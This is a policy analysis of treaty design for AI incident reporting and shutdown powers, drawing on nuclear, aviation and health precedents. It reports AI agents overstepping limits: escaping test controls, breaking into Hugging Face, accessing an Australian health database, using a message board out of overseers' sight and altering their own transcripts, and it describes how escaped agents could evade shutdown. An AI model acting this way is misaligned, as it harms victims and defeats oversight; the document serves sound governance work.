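A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Near misses may be common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in ten evaluation runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. If every laboratory had to send a full report on each such event, a small authority could soon receive more reports than it could read.

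The Future Society, a policy organisation, uses "emergency" for a faster-moving threat that needs immediate national or even international intervention, and reserves "crisis" for large-scale harm, often across borders. For a treaty, the useful distinction is whether there is still a threat to stop. A serious incident may be over before anyone reports it, but agents still running on other people's servers are an emergency even if they have done little damage so far.

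### Eight choices for the drafters

| Choice | What the clause must settle |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Whether the duty starts with harm, a breach of control or a near miss |
| Deadline | How long the reporter has, and whether time runs from the event, the first suspicion or confirmation |
| Reporter | Whether the developer, the agents' operator, the cloud company or the victim must report |
| Recipient | Whether the report goes to a national authority, a treaty body, the affected states or every party |
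| Content | What the first warning must contain, and what can wait for a later report |
| Confidentiality | Who may see details of unrepaired software flaws, trade secrets and victims' names |
| Protection from liability | Whether regulators and courts can use the report against whoever filed it |
| Penalty for silence | What a company or a state loses if it does not report |

Drafters have to settle most of these questions twice, because a company reports to its national authority, which then warns other states. If each step has a 72-hour deadline, the affected country may wait six days for a warning.

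The developer should not be the only party that reports incidents. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in first. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

Protection from liability is harder to settle. A company's lawyers will discourage a frank report if a court can treat it as an admission of fault, but full immunity would leave victims without compensation. A reasonable compromise is to make the report inadmissible in court but let claimants use the company's underlying logs.

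### The nuclear notification convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April, and the Soviet government announced the accident only that evening. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion, and it entered into force on 27 October 1986. A treaty on a narrow subject can therefore take effect much faster than the ozone and climate agreements did, at least after a disaster.

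The duty applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for another state's safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. It first reports the accident's nature, time and exact location, then supplies other available information, including the presumed cause, the weather and any protective measures. Other states may use this information freely unless the sender provides it in confidence. Each party names a contact point available around the clock.

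Much of the convention would suit an AI treaty. States must give a warning before anyone has confirmed harm abroad, but can report the cause later. The convention also covers all nuclear reactors, including military ones, though reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. An AI treaty could likewise require warnings about escaped military AI agents without opening military laboratories to inspectors.

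The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report. This is less serious for reactors because other countries eventually detect the fallout, as they did after Chernobyl in 1986. They would have nothing comparable to measure if an AI agent escaped inside a company's network. A government can also work out which countries lie downwind of a reactor, but an agent can reach a server in any country, so an AI warning should normally go to all parties.

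### Aviation's no-blame investigations

Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The state where an accident happens must notify the states that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft, with as little delay as possible. It then leads the investigation, and each of those states may send a representative. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within twelve months.

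The only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Prosecutors and courts can run separate proceedings, but states must restrict their access to evidence such as witness statements and cockpit recordings, unless an authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it could do to future investigations. In the United States, pilots can also report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

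Annex 13 also covers near misses. It defines a "serious incident" as an event with a high probability of an accident, so investigators can examine a near-collision between two airliners even if nobody was hurt. The message-board alert of 27 June would have been a good subject for this kind of investigation.

Aviation's practice of investigating causes separately from blame carries over well to AI incidents, and so does the right of several states to take part. The country where a developer trained a model, the country whose servers the model used and the country where the victim is could each send an investigator. Aviation investigators also decide for themselves which questions to ask, whereas METR agreed to answer only a specific set of questions at OpenAI.

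The evidence is less reliable than a flight recorder's, however, because an agent may be able to alter it, as OpenAI's agents had learned to do with their own transcripts. A treaty would have to require developers to keep logs where their agents could not access them. Investigators would also need to preserve the exact version of the model and its tools, because a company may replace them within weeks.

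### Disease outbreaks

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations of 2005 come closest to what an AI treaty needs. States wrote them by revising older rules after the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003, which China had been slow to report. Under the regulations, a national contact office asks whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it may spread internationally, and whether it may lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify the organisation within 24 hours of completing the assessment, even if the cause is unconfirmed. It must report smallpox, SARS, wild-type polio and new subtypes of human influenza whatever the answers.

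The World Health Organization can also ask the state concerned to verify information from other sources, such as scientists or the press. The state then has 24 hours to give an initial reply. After taking expert advice, the organisation's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern.

An AI treaty could copy the short questionnaire, the list of events that states must always report, and the power to ask about outside reports. With that power, a treaty body could have sent Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July to the American authority and asked which developer was running such agents.

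A government that reports an outbreak may suffer for it. South Africa told the World Health Organization about the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. If a state reported an escaped AI agent, its AI companies could similarly lose foreign customers. An AI report is also closer to an admission of fault, because somebody built and ran the system. The details of a new software flaw could also help criminals until someone repairs it, whereas a virus's genetic sequence mostly helps other countries prepare. The first warning should therefore go to all parties but leave out technical details that only the affected companies need.

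### Escalation criteria and their test

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, published in April, tried to work out which incidents deserve international attention. They started with 27 possible considerations and kept eight:

- whether AI contributed to the event
- whether the event falls within the rules' scope
- whether it meets a condition for immediate escalation
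- whether it belongs to a pattern of related events
- what kind of harm it has caused and how severe the harm is
- whether it can spread across borders
- whether the harm is irreversible
- whether it was a near miss or a warning of a hazard.

An assessor follows a flowchart to one of three results: an escalation, which starts an international response; an alert, which offers information or help; or no international action. The assessor skips the assessment of actual harm for events that could lead to catastrophe, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of the weights of a model that would make serious misuse much easier, or an AI system evading its frontier developer's control.

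The researchers applied the flowchart to ten documented incidents, then changed details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change. The flowchart led to escalation in five cases. One was the suspected Chinese state hacking campaign that used Claude Code. In another, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The others were psychological harm among chatbot users and two clusters of Russian influence operations.

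Two cases led to alerts. In one, an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, let researchers obtain 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The flowchart excluded three cases: an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

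The test revealed several weaknesses in existing reporting rules. Rules that require confirmed harm miss a theft of model weights, because the developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next. Rules that assess events one at a time miss harm that builds up through many small cases. Some legal wording, such as the EU's reference to infringement of fundamental rights obligations, is too hard to apply under time pressure. A later version of the paper adds that rules written for single events do not suit ongoing situations. OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but no particular event would have triggered a reporting deadline.

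A treaty body would need information from outside the AI industry as well as reports from developers, because developers can miss incidents. The Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, published propaganda so that AI models would learn from it. Gomez and colleagues report that intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found the operation, while developers' own systems did not detect it.

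The test covered only ten cases, and the team that judged them had also designed the criteria. The team accepts that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. None of the ten clearly involved an agent that had escaped from a frontier developer, so the test barely covered the criterion most relevant to this treaty. The Hugging Face incident, three months later, would have met that criterion, but only once somebody at OpenAI recognised what was happening.

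### What national laws require

Most countries could not pass on prompt reports because their own companies have no duty to file them. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter in AI but have no frontier developer. They found 27 operative provisions that require or recommend incident reporting, and 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the other is a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI.

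Eight of the jurisdictions had no reporting duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had none apart from EU law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU had a binding duty in force for AI model providers to report serious incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly found, in a different sample of 24 countries, that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

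The table adds the two American states with laws on frontier developers.

| Jurisdiction | Who reports | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Binding, with fines |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider | "Without undue delay"; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches under a voluntary code | Binding duty, with fines |
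| California | Frontier developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Binding |
| New York | Large frontier developer | 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
| South Korea | Financial company | "Immediately" | Voluntary |
| India | Organisation that suffers a cyber incident | 6 hours | Existing cybersecurity duty, which official guidance extends to some AI-assisted attacks |

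India's deadline is the shortest, but it comes from cybersecurity rules and does not cover AI failures in general. South Korea has a binding AI law with a compute threshold, but the country's only reporting provision is in guidance for financial companies. A draft rule under the AI law was out for consultation in summer 2026 and may fill part of that gap. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, but a company could have 15 days to report an incident in California and only three days to report the same incident in New York.

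Under the EU's "without undue delay" standard, a regulator could fine a provider that waited a year to report an incident, so Schwab and colleagues go a little too far in holding that a company cannot breach a duty with no stated period. But a regulator would struggle to prove a breach after only a week, and the first week may matter most.

No jurisdiction in the study has a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's voluntary code defines them but mostly lets the provider decide whether they are important enough to report. South Korea's non-binding financial guidance asks companies to report whenever a systemic AI incident may occur. India's plan for a national incident database separates reporting from punishment, much as aviation does.

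The study also found that every existing duty requires one organisation to report on its own systems, and no body is responsible for combining reports from several developers. A treaty could fill this gap. If agents from three companies began to exploit the same kind of software service, each authority might see one minor event, but a treaty body that received all three reports could recognise the pattern.

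### When OpenAI knew

Whether an incident report is late depends on when the deadline starts, as the Hugging Face incident shows. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, 70 days after an agent posted the first known note on 12 May. But legal deadlines usually run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, and different people at OpenAI knew different things at different times.

| What OpenAI knew | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
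|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team had seen some of the agents' activity as they reached the internet | 27 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: staff saw agents using the package service as a message board | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| 19 July: an alert led staff to start shutting the agents down | 20 July | 22 July | 3 August |
| 20 July: OpenAI and Hugging Face matched the stolen credentials | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August |

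OpenAI knew on 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Measured from then, its public statement the next day came at about the 24-hour limit and well within the other two. A rule that required a report only after confirmed harm to another company would not have produced an earlier warning.

It had known about a failure of its controls since at least 27 June. Counting from that date, a 24-hour deadline would have required a report twelve days before the attack began on 10 July, and a 72-hour deadline ten days before. The 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the third day of the attack. Counting from the events of late May would have given the authority more time, but it is less clear what the internal team understood then.

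Moving the start of the reporting period from 26 May to 20 July delays the report by 55 days, compared with 14 days for extending the deadline from 24 hours to 15 days. Negotiators should therefore spend more time on what starts the reporting period than on how long it lasts.

A near-miss rule that relied on the on-call staff's judgment would have failed on 27 June, because the staff saw no need to stop the run. The trigger should be something staff can check without predicting what will happen next, such as an agent using an unauthorised communication channel or outside connection. Many of these events will be harmless, so a monthly summary would be enough for most of them, but any agent that reaches an outside network should be reported within 24 hours.

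The American authority would then have had to decide whom to warn. Hugging Face is also an American company, so a duty to notify only affected foreign states might have produced no international warning.

### An agent in an Australian health service

At least one foreign government had a reason to want that warning. In September 2026, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database. OpenAI said the model had entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which covers the country's public health insurance, during internal training and evaluation in June. The company reported no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

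At least two months passed between the access and the public disclosure. It is unclear when OpenAI discovered the access and when it told Canberra, and those two dates matter more than the date of the disclosure. If staff noticed the access in June but OpenAI told Canberra only in September, it would have missed even a 15-day deadline by more than six weeks. If OpenAI found the access during its later investigation and told Canberra the same day, it would have met all three deadlines, and its failure would have been detecting the access too late.

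Australian AI rules would not have settled the matter. Schwab and colleagues found only two Australian provisions on serious incident reporting, and the one for model providers is non-binding guidance. Australia's data-breach law concerns personal information, so it probably did not apply if the agent saw only statistics. Schwab and colleagues warn that reporting channels borrowed from other fields may miss a serious AI incident because it does not involve the kind of harm the older law covers.

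Under a treaty, OpenAI would report the access to the American authority, which would have to tell Australia within a fixed time. OpenAI should also warn the affected agency directly, because the people who run the database can fix the vulnerability sooner than two foreign ministries can exchange messages.

### The US-China channel

The United States and China have gone furthest towards a direct arrangement between governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York on 20 September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during their latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

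President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The commitment appeared in statements that the White House published on 25 September and China's State Council on 26 September, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

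The statements are short and nearly identical. The two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House used "super intelligence", its name for AI in general, and promised the next exchange by November, while the Chinese text used "AI" and promised the exchange in November. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

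On 28 September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether Beijing had accepted a narrower, American approach to AI governance. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main forum but would also talk to Washington, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). On 8 October, spokeswoman Mao Ning declined to give a date for the first meeting of the China-US AI dialogue and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

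Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the United States and China had begun a new round of dialogue on AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) describes the two countries' warning channel as still planned, and Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that they were setting it up. He expected the American side to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. EconoTimes reported that by 17 November neither government had announced a separate date for the next exchange. Nor had they said who would staff the channel, what they would report or what either side should do after a warning.

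It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place, and there is no known announcement of any results. The two governments have agreed to create a channel, but nothing public shows that it is operating.

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and both ends test it every hour. In 1971 they also agreed on when they had to use such links, each promising to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The US-China AI channel has no published equivalent of that trigger. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

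If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, China could plausibly mistake the intrusion for a state cyberattack, because the traffic might look much the same. A call between the two governments would help only if someone answered it, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The reporting channel needs named officials on duty at all hours, regular test messages and a promise to reply within a set time.

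Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Governments will hesitate to send even that, because a warning shows a rival what the sender's models can do. The first message could therefore leave out the model and the developer, and give only the time of the intrusion, the network addresses the agents are using and a statement that nobody ordered it. That would be enough for the other side to block the traffic and hold back from retaliating.

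## Authority to order a shutdown

A government that receives a warning can block the agents' traffic on its own networks, but the agents keep running until someone who controls their software or servers stops them. Even OpenAI, which wanted to stop the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, needed ten days. Shutdown authority matters most when the company sees no danger, or when the servers are in another country. The developers who signed the Paris Declaration promised mechanisms for shutting models down, but did not agree that anyone else could order a shutdown.

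### Four kinds of shutdown

"Shutdown" can mean stopping one agent, withdrawing a model, halting a training run or switching off a data centre. These actions differ greatly in cost and affect different people, so a treaty would do better to give each its own procedure than to create one general power. The table shows a possible set of rules.

| What stops | Trigger | Who decides | Who carries it out | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
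|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, or one operator's agents | Use of a system or channel that nobody authorised | The operator, or the national authority if the operator refuses | The operator and its cloud company | Until someone has read the logs, usually a few days | The national authority, afterwards |
| A model in use | Tests or an incident reveal a dangerous ability that the safeguards do not contain | The authority that licensed the model; any other party, for its own territory | The developer and every company that hosts the model | 30 days, renewable on new evidence | A court, within days |
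| A training run | A breach of control, or abilities far above the developer's forecast | The authority of the state where the chips are | The developer, which first saves a copy of the model | Until the developer explains the event, up to a limit of some weeks | A technical panel, then a court |
| A data centre | Imminent grave harm that no narrower order can stop | The head of the national authority or a minister, in person | The data centre's operator, or the electricity company if the operator refuses | 24 to 72 hours | A judge, automatically |

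Stopping a single agent does little harm, so many people can safely have the power to do it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives as its simplest example the red button on an escalator, which anyone may press. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

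OpenAI's on-call staff also had a chance to stop the test on 27 June but advised against doing so. California's rules for oil refineries address this problem by guaranteeing every employee the right to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge the power to order one. A national authority could require the same in AI laboratories.

Withdrawing a model affects everyone who uses it, so users need to know what would end a shutdown order. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, it set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the changes each aircraft needed before it could fly again. An order against an AI model should likewise specify the repair that would end the order. It should also lapse after about 30 days unless the authority shows that the danger persists, because otherwise officials might never check the repair.

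Developers can pause a training run and resume it later with little loss except time, because they routinely save copies of the model during training. If chips that cost $1 billion last four years, each idle day wastes about $700,000, or roughly 1 per cent of the chip cost of a 90-day run. A training licence could specify when the developer must pause, which could often make a separate emergency order unnecessary.

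Switching off a data centre should be the last resort, because it cuts off customers who have nothing to do with the danger. Perez points out that it may also destroy the logs that investigators need.

### What existing laws allow

Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies by who can order a halt and what the halt applies to. Only seven contain binding provisions on stopping, and only three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU AI Act, the older of Korea's two laws and Vietnam's AI law. The others mostly suspend a service or a customer's right to use it.

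| Law | What a public authority can order | What the law leaves to companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Withdrawal or recall of a risky system; withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | Using the stop button; suspending a high-risk system in use |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Whether to build a shutdown function |
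| Korea, Framework Act on AI | An end to a violation, after an investigation | Managing risk and assigning people to oversee high-impact systems |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Suspension or recall after a serious incident | The first technical response to the incident |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) and human-like AI (2026) | Suspension or, under the 2026 rules, an end to a service if the provider refuses corrections or the case is serious | Stopping illegal content; limiting or stopping a human-like service that poses a major security threat |
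| California, AI Transparency Act | Nothing directly, but public lawyers can ask a court to make a customer stop using a system | Revoking the licence of a customer who has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content |

The EU and Korea have opposite gaps in their shutdown rules. In the EU, the maker of a high-risk system must build in a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", but no public authority can use it. The organisation using the system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, and must judge this largely from the maker's instructions. National authorities can order a recall, which may include disabling a system already in use, but they can give the company up to 15 working days to comply before they act themselves. That limit is much longer than the about four days that OpenAI's agents were inside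 Hugging Face's systems.

In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But Korean law doesn't require companies to build a shutdown function; the science minister can only recommend it. Because every agency head can request a shutdown, none is clearly responsible for doing so.

The European Commission has the strongest power over frontier models. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power mainly concerns a model's availability to others, so it is poorly suited to a model that a company uses only internally.

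The United States has no law on halting AI systems, so in June 2026 officials used export controls. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from that model and from Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government pointed to a method of getting around the safeguards but published neither a specific finding nor a legal basis. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and trained a filter to block it. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July.

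The withdrawal shows that a government can stop a frontier model quickly if the developer cooperates. But the withdrawal went much further than the order required, and outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in July, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after an incident of a kind defined in the bill. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The developer could then challenge the order in a federal appeals court. However, the secretary could not act until an incident had happened, and the bill sets no time limit on an order.

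Perez found that none of the frontier safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provides for halting a model that is already running. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger security controls, but continued to develop the model.

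### Missing powers and missing switches

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez had two AI models independently classify incidents from a public database, and resolved their disagreements by rules set in advance. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of 1,213 incidents, or 80 per cent. Of the 241 stops, companies made 76 by withdrawing or suspending their own systems, and automatic technical cut-offs accounted for 32.

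In 632 incidents, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) it required did not exist. For autonomous systems, technology was missing more often than legal authority, in 30 cases compared with 5.

These numbers are rough. The two AI models agreed in only 60 per cent of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, and the study's rules automatically counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The 30 autonomous systems without the necessary technology included 15 vehicles and 8 robots, but only 6 software agents. Still, the result suggests that a treaty should require companies to build and test ways to stop their systems, and should also give officials the power to order a stop.

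### When a stop is worth its cost

Officials will rarely be certain that a system is dangerous, so they need to know roughly how much evidence justifies a shutdown. Suppose shutting down a safe system does 1 unit of harm and failing to stop an incident does 50. If the probability of real danger is p, a shutdown prevents 50p units of harm on average and causes 1 - p. It prevents more harm than it causes when p is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

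An authority that followed this rule would often be wrong. Out of 100 alarms that each had a 2 per cent chance of being real, 98 would be false. Stopping the system every time would cost 98 and prevent harm worth 100, so the policy would be barely worthwhile, but newspapers would report 98 mistakes. Parliament might abolish the power long before the second real emergency. The authority therefore needs quick ways to lift a false stop, and probably a fund to compensate the companies affected.

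The 2 per cent threshold also depends on the stop preventing all the harm. If the stop comes too late to prevent more than half, the threshold rises to about 4 per cent. If the stop would prevent all the harm but hospitals depend on the system, so that a false stop does 10 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold is about 17 per cent. Officials should therefore need much stronger evidence to switch off a data centre than to stop one agent.

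Nobody can precisely measure the harm from an unnecessary shutdown or from a failure to stop a dangerous system. The company loses money when a shutdown is unnecessary, while people in other countries may suffer when an incident isn't stopped. A company that decides alone will therefore tend to set the threshold for a shutdown too high, even if it acts in good faith. An authority that loses nothing by ordering an unnecessary shutdown may set it too low.

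### A power in every country

The simplest international arrangement would require each state to have domestic authority to order a shutdown. The treaty would specify what that authority must cover, and each state would pass the necessary law and name an official whom other states could reach at any hour. States could decide quickly, and companies would share their secrets only with their own governments.

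The duty should cover cloud companies and data centres as well as developers. Perez found no law in force that provides for halting an agent through its servers, chips or power supply. In the earlier example of a Canadian model on Singaporean servers, Singapore would need authority over the servers, because the Canadian developer might be unable to stop agents that a customer had set up on them.

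A state with the power to order a shutdown may still decline to use it. If American officials had believed that OpenAI's tests were safe, or had not wanted to hold back a leading company, a domestic shutdown power would have changed nothing. To test whether states are able to act, the treaty could require regular exercises in which each authority stops a test system and reports how long it took. These exercises would not show whether a state was willing to order a real shutdown.

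### A right to ask another state

A second arrangement would let a state under attack from agents ask the state hosting them to intervene. The Budapest Convention on computer crime has a similar procedure for evidence. One party can ask another to preserve computer data quickly, and the second must keep the data for at least 60 days while the first prepares a formal request. Under the 1988 UN convention on drug trafficking, a state that suspects a foreign ship can ask the country where the ship is registered for permission to board it, and that country must answer promptly.

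A request to stop an agent would identify the servers or network addresses, describe the harm and include some evidence. The host state would then have a few hours to either stop the agent for, say, 72 hours or explain its refusal. Australia could have made such a request if it had noticed an OpenAI agent in its health statistics service in June, even without knowing which model was responsible.

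The host state remains free to refuse a request to shut down an agent, and the request may reveal how the victim detects intrusions. Such requests also work less well as agents spread. If copies run in five states and each state independently agrees with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all five agree is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. One refusal could leave enough copies running to restart the rest.

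### Orders from a treaty council

A council could issue orders that the host state would be legally required to carry out. The UN Security Council can already bind states in this way if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members vetoes the decision. Scholefield and colleagues' proposal to let AI safety institutes pause development would go part of the way toward such a power.

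The national authority would have to send the council's order to the company, because council staff could not enter a laboratory and shut down a system themselves. Each party would therefore need a domestic law that made council orders enforceable within a fixed number of hours. If a state ignored an order, the other parties would have a dispute about enforcement, up to and including the use of force, while the agents kept running.

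Binding orders make most sense for a large training run that several states consider dangerous, because such a run lasts for weeks and a council can meet in time. They make less sense for agents already attacking a company, where a director could issue a short provisional order, which the council would then confirm or let lapse.

### Shared control of the chips

States could also build the power to shut down an AI system into its hardware. Perez describes proposals for AI chips that would stop working unless their digital authorisation was renewed at regular intervals, so no one would have to order a shutdown. If states shared the keys used to renew the authorisation, a host government could not quietly ignore a decision to stop a system.

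Britain and the United States shared control of nuclear missiles in a comparable way. From 1959 to 1963, launching the American Thor missiles based in England required a British and an American officer each to turn a key. A missing key would have kept the missiles from launching, but a missing key for AI chips could shut down a hospital's computers.

The interval between renewals determines how quickly a state can shut down a system by refusing to renew its chips' permissions. If permissions last 30 days, a dangerous system could run for up to a month after the refusal. If they last one day, a broken connection to the licensing server could stop every chip that depends on that server within a day. A treaty could set short intervals for the largest clusters and longer ones for hospitals and other essential services, but developers would then have a reason to hide their work in a hospital's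 cluster.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated control through special chip features as low in readiness in July 2025, meaning that it lacked working prototypes or that important parts of it were still undefined. Older chips without these features would also remain in use for years. The paper rated tracking chip shipments and imposing controls at data centres as high in readiness, with no technological obstacle to either.

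For now, the best arrangement is probably for each party to have the domestic power to order a shutdown, and for other parties to have the right to request one. A council could then handle refused requests and the largest training runs. Shared shutdown keys would mainly be useful between states that don't trust each other, but they would require far more trust than the United States and China now have.

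### Voting rules for emergencies

If a council can order a stop, its voting rule determines how often it will act. Suppose it has five members, each of whom votes for a stop with probability 0.8 in a real emergency and 0.1 in a false alarm. Under unanimity, the chance of action in a real emergency is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent. Under majority rule, the council acts if three, four or five members vote yes:

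10 x 0.8^3 x 0.2^2 + 5 x 0.8^4 x 0.2 + 0.8^5 = 0.94

The last column of the table totals the harm across 100 alarms, two of which are real. As before, each emergency that the council fails to stop counts as 50 and each false stop counts as 1.

| Yes votes needed | Real emergencies stopped | False alarms that lead to a stop | Average cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (unanimity) | 33% | 0.001% | 67 |
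| 4 | 74% | 0.05% | 26 |
| 3 (majority) | 94% | 0.9% | 7 |
| 2 | 99% | 8% | 9 |
| 1 | 99.97% | 41% | 40 |

At these costs, a majority vote does best. Unanimity almost eliminates false stops but is only modestly better than never acting, which would cost 100. If ten of the 100 alarms were real, requiring two votes would do better than requiring three, so a council might reasonably set a lower threshold for a short stop than for a long one.

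Shared chip keys reverse the rule. If all five members must agree to renew a chip's permission, any one of them can stop the chip by refusing. In this case, shown in the bottom row of the table, 41 per cent of false alarms lead to a stop.

The calculation assumes that members vote independently, but real governments do not. They may all read the same report from the same company or intelligence agency, and allies often vote together. In the extreme case, where all five members always vote alike, every voting rule would lead to a shutdown in 80 per cent of real emergencies and 10 per cent of false alarms, so the majority rule would lose most of its advantage. More votes help only if members have different evidence, so there is good reason to let several of them send their own technical experts.

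A government will also be reluctant to vote against its own companies. If one of the five always votes no, a unanimity rule never produces a shutdown, while the other four still reach three votes in 82 per cent of real emergencies. The consensus rule in the main MIRI draft would therefore be weak in cases involving American or Chinese laboratories.

Excluding the host state from the vote would solve this, but the United States would be unlikely to join a treaty on those terms. It might accept a shutdown order passed by majority vote that expired after 72 hours unless the host state agreed to extend it. Three days would be enough to examine the logs and disconnect most agents, but not to determine whether a training method was safe.

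### What an off-switch cannot reach

Even a valid order to a willing company may not stop everything. An agent's model and the software that carries out its instructions often run on servers belonging to different firms. Perez lists six places where someone can intervene:

- **The model:** it stops producing instructions, but the software may still carry out earlier ones.
- **The connections to tools:** the agent loses access to one service and may try another.
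- **The server running the agent's software:** that copy stops, but someone can start it again elsewhere.
- **The servers running the model:** the model stops answering, but the agent's software may still be running.
- **The chips:** the computation stops, if anyone has built in a way to block it.
- **The electricity supply:** everything at that site stops, possibly with the loss of its logs.

In the OpenAI incident, stopping agents one at a time would have left their shared notes on the message board for the next agents to read.

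A system running in one or a few known data centres is fairly straightforward to shut down. Barnett and colleagues doubt that anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. They mention research into turning off parts of the electricity grid, electromagnetic weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyber weapons. Any of these could easily do more damage than the system itself. Cloud companies and banks could reduce the need for such measures by checking their customers' identities, which would make it harder for an escaped system to rent servers or move money.

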